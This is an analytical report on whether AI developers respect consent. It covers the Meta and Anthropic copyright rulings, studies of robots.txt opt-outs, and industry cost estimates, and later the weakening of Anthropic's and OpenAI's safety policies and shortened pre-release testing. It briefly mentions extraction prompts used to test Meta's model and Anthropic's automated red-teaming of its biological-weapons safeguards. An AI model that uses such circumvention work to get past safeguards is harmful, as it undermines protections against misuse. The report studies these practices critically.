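Meta's case is more useful for the claim that consent gives way before substantive goals, because Meta did set out to get permission. The following account comes from Chhabria's order in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and the parties didn't dispute most of it.

Meta tried to negotiate with several major publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But publishers generally didn't hold the right to license books for AI training. That right remained with individual authors, and no organisation could license it for them collectively. Publishers that did hold the right had it only for particular regions. Some publishers ignored Meta's approaches, and only one named a price.

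In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether its books would improve a model. If they did, Meta planned to arrange licences for those works or similar ones. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences, it decided to train on the LibGen copies themselves. The order says this followed "escalation to CEO Mark Zuckerberg", but does not say that he approved it. Meta then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books Meta could have licensed from certain publishers, and abandoned the negotiations. In 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries.

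In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the authors' lawyers went further, arguing that Meta gave up on licences because it had found free substitutes, and that the difficulty of negotiating was an excuse. They cited an engineer's testimony that Meta didn't need to proceed with one publisher because LibGen already had 90 percent of that publisher's books. They also quoted a strategy document from June 2024, when Meta was seeking licences again. It proposed approaching only the publishers with the most books missing from Anna's Archive and from the data Meta had gathered from the web. One of its criteria for buying data was that the seller should have "proper consents" from publishers or authors.

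A lawyer's brief presents the most damaging reading of an opponent's documents, and Meta disputed that reading. But the engineer's testimony fits Chhabria's account, in which Meta compared the catalogues and then dropped the talks.

### The danger of buying one licence

The same brief quotes an internal Meta document saying that if the company licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". The brief doesn't identify the speaker, and Chhabria doesn't mention the remark in his account of why the negotiations failed. So at least one person at Meta expressed this fear, but it isn't clear how much it influenced the decision.

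The fear made legal sense. Under the fourth fair use factor, a court may ask whether copying deprived the author of income she could otherwise have earned, and a developer that pays for some books helps prove that such income exists.

Suppose a publisher offers its catalogue for $2 million, and the licence would protect the developer from a lawsuit with an expected cost of $3 million. On its own, the licence is worth buying. But the developer has also copied from thousands of other owners, and losing to them would cost $1 billion. If the licence raises the chance of that loss from 20 percent to 22 percent, it adds $20 million to the expected cost, so the developer refuses. One more licence adds much less risk for a developer that has already signed fifty, so the first is the hardest to get. The law can therefore discourage a company from asking permission even when asking would be easy and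 the owner would say yes.

American judges have since disagreed about whether licences matter in this way. Alsup and Chhabria both held that authors had no right to the market for licensing books as training data, at least where the training is transformative. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that Chhabria considered the contrary argument circular, because a lost fee counts as harm only if the developer owed a fee to begin with. On this view, Meta could have licensed books without weakening its defence. But in September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, counted a potential licensing market against a developer. It added that the absence of licences to others doesn't disprove that a market exists, so a developer can't protect itself by refusing to sign any.

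The main claims about the three companies rest on evidence of different strength:

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos | People who spoke to The New York Times | Press report |
| Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies | Alsup's order | Accepted by the judge before trial, then settled |
| Meta sought licences, then used LibGen and stopped negotiating | Chhabria's order | Undisputed |
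| Someone at Meta feared that one licence would weaken its defence | Internal document quoted by the plaintiffs | Genuine fear likely, influence unproven |

### Money, belief or difficulty

Competition isn't the only possible reason the companies didn't ask. They may have wanted to save money, sincerely believed they needed no permission, or found permission impractical to get.

Saving money explains only part of what the companies did. Meta was willing to discuss paying $100 million for licences, about 0.02 percent of the $460 billion or more in revenue it forecast from generative AI over ten years. Anthropic spent millions on paper books. But nobody knows what every author would have charged. If a million authors had each wanted $3,000, paying them would have cost $3 billion. Judge Alsup, however, found no justification for the pirated library except "Anthropic's pocketbook and convenience".

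The companies had grounds for believing in fair use. In 2015 an appeals court had allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine without the authors' permission, and Anthropic argued that the same logic covered training. Two judges later agreed that training was transformative. But the companies' staff were less confident about the pirated sources. One Meta employee wrote that using pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold", and according to another document, Meta would in no case disclose publicly that it had trained on LibGen. That secrecy suggests that Meta expected people to object if they knew. It doesn't prove that Meta thought it was breaking the law, since the same document also raised concerns about press coverage and the company's position with regulators.

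Getting consent was also difficult, though how difficult depended on the kind of text. Sy Damle, a lawyer for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that models need so much data that "even collective licensing really can't work". This is plausible for millions of anonymous forum posts but less so for books, since a developer could seek permission for most of them through publishers. According to the *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Meta estimated that a typical licensing deal took about six weeks, and in 2024 it was negotiating with 14 rights holders for text. All thirteen plaintiffs said they were open to licensing their books, but Meta had approached none of them.

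Time and trouble seem to be the main reasons consent gave way. Both companies were prepared to spend money, but they gave up when they had to negotiate with people who might be slow or refuse. That kind of delay hurts a company more when it is in a race.

It is unclear how much the race contributed. Chhabria wrote that companies were "racing" to develop generative AI and had been "unable to resist the temptation" to use copyrighted works without permission. He was describing the industry in general and didn't trace Meta's decision to a particular rival's actions. A Meta employee did call it "really important for us to get books data ASAP". But Anthropic's "slog" remark was about effort and didn't mention competitors, and its first downloads came almost two years before ChatGPT set off the commercial rush.

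The best comparison, with people outside the AI race, also counts against competition as the main cause. Google didn't ask authors for permission before it scanned their books for search, and academic researchers didn't ask for permission to use training data even when their models earned nothing. The race therefore can't be the whole reason people inside it didn't ask.

Competition could also lead developers to seek consent again, because once the free copies ran out, they were competing for text that only its owners could supply. In a 2024 strategy document, Meta noted that competitors were "securing large partnerships" for training data and listed deals with News Corp, the *Financial Times* and *The Atlantic*.

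### What the companies kept

The ordering claim also needs a goal that survived while consent gave way. A capable model doesn't count, because it was the prize itself.

A better candidate is preventing the model from reproducing the authors' books. A chatbot that recited whole novels would hurt the novelists, and both companies worked to prevent this. Meta trained its models not to repeat long passages, and its own expert, even using prompts designed to extract such passages, got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Anthropic placed filters between its model and the user. Both companies protected authors from one harmful result without asking them for permission, as the ordering claim predicts.

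However, the companies had selfish reasons to keep this goal. Alsup said the case would have been different if Claude had given users infringing text, so the filters helped Anthropic win in court. Asking for permission might have weakened a company's defense, according to the theory in Meta's internal document. This fits the simpler rule from the software race, that competitors drop whatever is slow and unrewarded, and doesn't show that consent went first because it was a procedure.

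Meta is the clearest of the three cases. It planned to license the books it found useful, but abandoned that plan within months while continuing to pursue a better model. However, Meta had already trained the first Llama model, released in February 2023, on the pirated books in Books3 while it was hoping to license others, so competition didn't corrupt a company that had been careful to ask permission.

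### Lawful without permission

Developers say they don't need permission to train on authors' work. Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, but not over what people learn from it. Judge Alsup took this view of training. He reasoned that authors can charge for a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to make a reader pay each time she remembers it or draws on it to write something new. Critics don't need a novelist's permission to quote a bad sentence either, and criticism would be worse if they did. Developers add that useful technology might never be built if every author could refuse.

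Chhabria rejected the comparison with readers because anyone with a chatbot might produce thousands of competing novels in an afternoon, which a child who learns to write from novels can't do. He thought that so many new works could reduce what authors earn, which would often make it illegal to train on protected works without permission. He ruled for Meta only because these thirteen authors had presented no useful evidence of such harm. He also called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, since companies expecting to make billions or trillions of dollars from it would find a way to pay.

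Even if Alsup is right that the law lets developers train without consent, he hasn't shown that anyone consented. A photographer who uses a customer's portrait without asking doesn't have her permission, even if no statute requires it. Someone can reasonably accept that training should be legal and still object that a company trained a commercial product on her blog about her divorce, which felt private to her, without telling her.

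A developer might reply that people often have no claim to be asked. A shopkeeper doesn't need his neighbour's consent to open a competing shop, even though it may ruin the neighbour. This is a good argument against requiring consent for every use that affects someone, but it is weaker when the developer needs the person's own work to build the competing product.

Copyright law also tends to replace permission with payment. Chhabria pointed out that a company that loses on fair use often has to buy a licence and can then carry on. Authors in the Anthropic settlement will get about $3,000 per work, before costs. This doesn't restore their choice to say no, though some may think it generous for a book that had stopped selling.

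### The law in late 2026

No American court has settled whether developers may train chatbots on copyrighted work without permission. The California rulings don't bind other courts. The Third Circuit's September 2026 decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* binds the federal trial courts in its region, but it concerned a different kind of AI.

ROSS, a start-up that wanted to compete with the legal research service Westlaw, asked Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, to license its content. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) recounts that Thomson Reuters refused, and that ROSS then obtained training material a third party had built from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court held that this wasn't fair use, since ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw and could have trained on the judicial opinions themselves, which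 are free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which only retrieved existing passages, from models that generate new text.

The largest open case combines lawsuits by news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to rule that training on news articles is fair use, and he hadn't ruled by early November. OpenAI also turned the old custom of treating silence as permission into a legal argument, claiming that when ChatGPT reads live web pages, it has an implied licence from sites that didn't opt out.

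Other places start from different defaults:

| Place | Commercial training on copyrighted work | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on fair use, case by case | The owner, by suing |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner opts out | The owner, by objecting in advance |
| United Kingdom | No general exception | The developer, by asking |

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may copy for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. An opt-out does little for owners who don't know about it or can't use it, and sites and platforms often make the choice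 for the people who write on them.

British law allows people to copy works for data analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like Europe's, but musicians and writers protested, and the government later stopped calling this its preferred option. On paper the existing rule gives authors the most control of the three. But it covers only copying in Britain, and developers can train elsewhere. In 2025 Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI, a British company, because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain.

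None of these rules helps an author who doesn't know that a developer has used her work. California therefore passed a law requiring developers of generative AI, from January 2026, to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak against its will and taking its trade secrets, because rivals could learn from the disclosures which data it had found valuable. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Publishing a summary is a far weaker requirement than obtaining consent, but xAI's objection is more directly about competition than anything in the Anthropic or Meta records.

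## How much does it cost developers to respect consent?

Developers who say they can't afford consent usually mean they can't afford to ask every owner's permission first. They could follow less demanding rules instead, and researchers have measured how much some of these cost.

| Standard | What the developer does | Text whose owner has said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honouring opt-outs | Leaves out websites that refuse AI crawlers | Uses it |
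| Open licences only | Trains on text that anyone may reuse, or that is too old for copyright | Leaves it out |
| Individual permission | Asks each owner and waits for an answer | Leaves it out until the owner agrees |

Only individual permission is consent in the full sense. An open licence falls short of that, because someone who released her lecture notes under one in 2012 was probably thinking of students and not considering that the notes might be used to train chatbots.

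### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developer honours opt-outs. They call the loss the data compliance gap:

gap = score of a model trained on everything − score of a model trained without the refused pages.

The two models must have the same design and differ only in their training text. The researchers started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and checked each site's robots.txt file from January 2025. Removing the sites that blocked AI crawlers took out 8 percent of the tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The researchers then trained one model on the full collection and one on the reduced collection, using 100 billion tokens for each. Both models were very small by commercial standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers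 inside a model.

On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8 percent, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. That difference is noise, since the model with less text was ahead by more than five points on one test alone. Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which cut roughly another 4 percent of the tokens. The average was then 42.6 percent.

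Honouring opt-outs did make models worse in some ways. The model trained without the refused pages was worse with facts from tables and lists, and was fooled more often by statements altered to mislead it. There was also a loss in medicine. To measure it with less compute, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and ran the last 100 billion tokens of training twice, once with refused medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central added back. Adding those sites raised the score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. The biomedical score didn't rise in a shorter version of the experiment, however, so the size of the medical loss is uncertain.

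The general gap may be so small partly because this filtering doesn't fully honour refusals. It leaves out a website but not the copies of its articles on blogs and other sites, which often don't block crawlers. Before the filtering, 0.354 percent of the documents in the collection shared a long identical passage with the *New York Times* website. Afterwards 0.267 percent still did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained.

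The comparison also leaves out some of the refused text. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt files, so sites that had always blocked its crawler were missing from both models' training data. The gap between the models therefore doesn't show the full gain a developer would get from ignoring refusals altogether.

### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre applied opt-outs to much larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

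The team ranked websites by how much text they supplied, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and fetched the robots.txt file of every site it could still reach. If a site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, the team removed all its pages going back to 2013. Training datasets normally apply a refusal only from the day a crawler finds it, so an owner who first heard about AI training in 2023 can't withdraw what a crawler copied in 2015. Applying refusals retroactively removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. The team still assumed permission where it found no refusal, including for sites that had gone offline.

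Before any training as chatbots, the large Apertus model compared with models of similar size from Meta and Alibaba as follows:

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 69.8% | 72.5% |

Apertus did about as well as Llama on tests of language understanding but worse on tests of factual knowledge. Honouring opt-outs may explain some of this difference, but nobody can tell how much, because the team didn't train a second Apertus with the refused pages included. The team also filtered out toxic text and used a training method that stops a model from memorising passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they also set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, too low for the 70B version. OLMo 2, another model with public training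 data, scored 62.0 percent on the same factual tests with fewer than half the parameters, so choices other than size affect the scores.

### Does the result hold for the largest models?

The near-zero gap may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are far more capable than Apertus or the models it was compared with. Larger models memorise more readily, so they may learn more from a rare medical article that a small model would forget. The gap would then grow with model size. However, Fan and colleagues found that the gap on one set of factual tests narrowed with longer training.

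A large developer could investigate this without training two complete models. In the medical experiment, the researchers ran only 100 billion of the 1.7 trillion tokens twice, which added about 6 percent to the training. Repeating only that part would show what the refused text adds at the end of training, but not over a whole run.

At least one large company seems to have found the burden of respecting consent acceptable. Fan and colleagues report that Apple lets websites use robots.txt to keep their pages out of its models.

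### Openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues (2025) tested the second standard by building the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, computer code and encyclopedias. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as the first two generations of Meta's Llama models of the same size.

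This shows that a developer can build a useful language model without treating anyone's silence as consent. But those Llama models date from 2023, and the larger training run used 2 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus. A developer who needs much more text has to train repeatedly on what it has, pay for more, or use web pages whose owners have said nothing. The open-licence standard is therefore likely to become harder to meet as models grow, whereas the opt-out standard removes a roughly fixed share of the text.

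### Whose refusal is it?

Honouring an opt-out respects a person's choice only if that person chose to opt out. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind three widely used training collections and found that refusals were rising quickly. Restrictive rules covered 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample. Owners, especially large ones, seemed to be withdrawing permission.

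*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined who had written websites' refusals to be used for AI training. The study covered 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Companies that host websites or provide their software often write the robots.txt file, so Lawenda compared each file with these companies' standard templates. The companies' default settings accounted for between 15 and 78 percent of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

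He calls this delegated consent, meaning a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. How many of a platform's sites refuse depends mostly on whether the refusal is on from the start:

| Company | Setting | Sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60–67% |
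| Cloudflare (web infrastructure) | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.2% |

Between August and September 2026, the same line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of the 25 Shoptet shops whose archived files Lawenda checked. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 percent to 0.84 percent. A shop owner whose site now refuses AI training may never have heard of the setting, and might want chatbots to have information about her products.

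A Squarespace customer's silence is no better as evidence of what he wants. Suppose only 2 percent of customers ever change a default setting. Developers can then use 98 percent of the sites if the default allows it, and 2 percent if the default refuses. The customers and their opinions are the same in both cases, so neither figure measures how many would say yes if asked.

Some owners clearly do decide for themselves. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others, and in Poland, Hungary and Germany the most common kind of opt-out was a file that matched no other site's. (Many of these individual files also looked machine-made, so owners wrote fewer of them than the count suggests.)

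Lawenda's opt-out rates are also probably too low, because he took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it. When he drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains instead, 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list.

A platform can ask people for consent and get an answer without much delay. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Answering takes a few seconds, and developers can read the recorded decision automatically. But an author whose work appears on someone else's site isn't asked, because the site's owner decides for her.

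### The case against stricter rules

Opponents of a permission rule argue that it would cost the public far more than it would give authors. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a brief written for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, and paid for by Meta, makes this case. It estimates that unrestricted training could add €1.2 trillion to the European Union's output by 2035. An opt-out rule would keep €942 billion of that gain compared with a permission rule, and letting owners refuse would cost the remaining €258 billion.

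These figures are consistent only if a permission rule would eliminate the entire €1.2 trillion. That is a strong assumption, because developers could still use openly licensed text and buy licences for the rest. The estimate for opt-outs, more than a fifth of the possible gain, also looks high given that Fan and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge in their small models. Legal uncertainty and paperwork, which Biga counts among the costs of opt-outs, might explain part of the difference.

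He also argues that requiring permission gives too many people a veto, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. This is serious for a railway that has to cross a hundred farms, because one refusal can stop the line. Even if each farmer is 99 percent likely to sell, the chance that all of them sell is only 37 percent. But if 1 percent of authors refuse to let a developer train on their books, the developer can still use the books of the other 99 percent. A refusal does more damage when one publisher controls much of a field, as the medical results suggest.

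Biga's argument about transaction costs is stronger, because finding millions of owners takes time even if nearly all of them would agree. He adds that developers can easily move to countries with looser rules. He acknowledges that some would call this a race to the bottom but thinks lawmakers can't ignore it. So governments, like companies, may abandon consent because a rival doesn't require it.

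Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* estimates that restrictions in Europe put €600 billion of value at risk. Preiss (2026), in *Tech group warns EU copyright overhaul could put €600bn in AI value*, describes the study as commissioned by industry. *The TDM equation* also claims that complex reasoning falls by 50 percent when developers have restricted access to copyrighted text. If so, the restriction must be much tighter than the opt-outs that Fan and colleagues tested, or larger models must depend on the missing text far more than small ones do.

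Another economic report, described by the financial news site PYMNTS, instead recommends a statutory licence, which would let developers use any work for a modest royalty. The report estimates that this would produce about $14 billion more in annual welfare than the next best policy. It warns that letting developers train for free would weaken the incentive to create new work, and it criticises opt-outs for reducing access. A statutory licence would spare developers from searching for millions of owners, but it would take away the owners' right to refuse.

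The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is more concerned about small developers. It opposes AB 412, a Californian bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works they trained on. In a letter to the state senate, EFF (2026) argued that the bill would entrench the large companies that can afford to attempt compliance. The bill exempts universities and governments but not independent programmers who adapt existing models. It requires disclosure rather than permission, but EFF made a similar point about licensing in Techdirt's *California’s A.B. 412* (2025), saying that few companies could afford to license enough material to build a model.

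It is reasonable to worry that respecting consent burdens small developers more than large ones, because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If lawyers and record-keeping cost $5 million, that is 0.1 percent of a $5 billion budget but more than a start-up with $3 million has. The problem is smaller under looser standards, such as honouring opt-outs or using open licences. The Apertus team has published its filtering code and the Common Pile is free, so a small developer can meet those standards without repeating all the work.

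EFF also says that the information AB 412 would require often doesn't exist. The software industry group BSA (2026) adds that the bill would burden businesses that only customise someone else's model. The republished newspaper articles support their case, since even researchers who were trying to remove text whose owners had refused consent couldn't find all of it. Their case is weaker for books, since Meta managed to compare its pirated library with publishers' catalogues.

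### Expensive or slow?

Honouring opt-outs costs developers little money and takes little time. A program that fetched 100 robots.txt files a second could check two million sites in less than six hours, and the loss in model performance seems to be small. Still, the developers of the first chatbots may not have ignored many refusals. Among the 20 sites that lost the most pages in Fan and colleagues' filtering, OpenAI's crawler began to appear on blocklists only in mid-2023, after GPT-4 had come out.

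Asking each author for permission is expensive and slow. A company could contact a million authors in a year with 500 people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $50 million, half of what Meta discussed spending on licences, before any fees to the authors. Hiring more people would let the company talk to more authors at once, but it wouldn't make each author answer sooner.

For books, delay was probably the bigger obstacle, as Meta's failed negotiations suggest. Implement Consulting Group estimates that delaying Europe's adoption of AI by one year would cost €175 billion, which also suggests how much the industry values time. The trade group CCIA Europe (2026) objects that mandatory licensing would create "transactional bottlenecks", but it supports voluntary deals and opt-outs through robots.txt. However, an industry group has reason to complain about bottlenecks rather than prices, and Biga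 also objects to mandatory fees, at least while the technology is young.

Consent can give way even when checking for it causes little delay. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that scrapers, the programs that collect web pages, obey robots.txt only selectively, although a computer can check it quickly. AI developers do not run every scraper, but the finding suggests that even a quick and cheap procedure can fail if nobody penalises those who ignore it.

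## What have AI companies given up as competition tightened?

AI companies made written promises about safety, and some have since rewritten them, so anyone can compare the old text with the new. These policies are a better test than training data of whether consent, deliberation and due process give way before substantive goals do, because the companies rarely promised authors that they would ask before training on their books. However, the companies were already competing when they wrote the first versions.

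The substantive goal in these policies is to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, such as the risk that a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The procedural commitments concern how the company decides to train or release a model. It may promise to test the model for a set time, publish the results before launch, consult outsiders, or pause when safeguards are missing. The promise to pause is partly substantive, because a company that trains without the safeguards accepts more risk.

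### A promise with a footnote

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated the promise explicitly. The company committed to comparing each model in training with any existing model that needed its third level of security. If the new model was at least as capable and Anthropic had not yet achieved that security, it would stop training until it had.

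Anthropic weakened this in a footnote, writing that it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the American government to act.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Under this clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, but this condition permits a large drop. For example, if OpenAI's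 safeguards stopped 95 of every 100 misuse attempts and the rival's stopped 40, OpenAI could relax its own until they stopped only 50, provided it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

Both clauses are exemptions, like the one a town council might use for urgent projects, and the company itself decides when a rival's conduct justifies using one.

### Smaller changes

Anthropic had already loosened its policy several times before 2026:

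| Date | Change | What it loosened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | A procedure |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A procedure |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | A safety standard |

Anthropic (2026) admits, on its page of past versions, that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. This is reasonable, since forcing testers to stop before they are done doesn't help them. But the longer interval also lets the company improve a model for up to six months before it has to run the full tests again. None of the explanations for these changes mentions a rival.

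In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what its third security level had to achieve. This level is meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the list of thieves it had to stop. It now also exempted sophisticated insiders acting on their own, meaning employees who have, or can ask for, access to the systems that process the weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. It cancelled no test or report, so someone who looked only for missing procedures would have found nothing wrong.

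### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. The third version separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it moves the strictest requirements into the recommendations. In an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says when it will still delay a highly capable model:

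| Situation | Promise in May 2025 | Promise in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay, but only while its lead is significant |
| Rivals are close and all of them are careful | The same | Delay until it is as careful as they are |
| Rivals are close and one is careless | The same, unless it lowers the requirements | None |

In the first situation, the company will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose the safeguards need five months of work and the nearest rival is three months behind. After two months, Anthropic might judge that its remaining one-month lead was no longer significant and end the delay with the safeguards unfinished. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team likewise takes more precautions the further it is ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,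 has since written that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise will seldom require a long delay.

In the third situation, the most competitive, Anthropic promises no delay. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix about competitors.

Anthropic gave up a promise that could have halted training, but it also took on new procedures. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Outside experts must review some reports and may publish their criticism,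 but they can't stop the company from proceeding. The chief executive and one designated officer normally make that decision.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. One was to build a system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. So a company can keep a promise that nobody can enforce, at least when keeping it doesn't delay a model.

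### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer who stops while others continue can make the world less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its place at the front, where it can do useful safety research and influence policy. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

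Anthropic (2026), announcing the change, gave further reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to prove them dangerous. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had done less than it hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
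- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. A report from the research organisation RAND described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept its old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The promise would have stayed on paper but had no effect, so openly repealing it was at least more honest. The AI commentator thezvi makes the same point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but criticises the company for replacing firm commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

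Not all of these reasons come from competition. A company with no rivals would also struggle with ambiguous tests, though it could wait for a slow trial to finish.

Whether a lone pause does harm depends on quantities nobody can measure well. Suppose the industry has a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic pauses. If Anthropic continues, its research lowers that risk by 1 percentage point by making other companies' models safer, but its own underprotected models add some risk. The total is 5.5 percent if they add half a point, so continuing is safer, but 7 percent if they add 2 points, in which case Anthropic should have paused. The 6 percent is also uncertain because it depends on whether rivals would slow down in response, and Gan and the Chicago model differ on that. The company making the estimate also earns more money if it concludes that it should continue.

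### Shorter tests and late reports

The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the testing, some of whom blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

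Automation can shorten a test without making it worse. A program that asks a model ten thousand questions overnight does the work of a large team. But one GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. If finding them depends on a tester having a new idea, more time would help more than a faster program.

Companies have also published safety documents late. In 2023 Google and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House they would report on the capabilities and risks of each significant new model. Two years later there were several gaps, including one at xAI, which did not take part in that first promise:

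| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate report |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 |

Google said its March release was experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need its own report. Both explanations rely on a label that the company chooses.

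Google may have run the tests and known everything in its report before the launch. But anyone deciding in those three weeks whether to use the model had to do so without the report. A critic who found a serious problem could no longer prevent the release, so even an accurate report couldn't serve as a check on that decision.

These cases appear to fit the claim that procedure gives way before substantive goals, because the companies continued to profess the same safety goals. But the cases include no comparison with a developer under less pressure, and a company might also publish late because it is badly organised.

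### Four companies compared

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for a wider pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He defines ethics suppression as when a company has formal ethical oversight that has little effect on its decisions. It differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its reputation. Suppression can happen even when a company sets up a review team in good faith, for example if it overrules the team whenever a launch is near.

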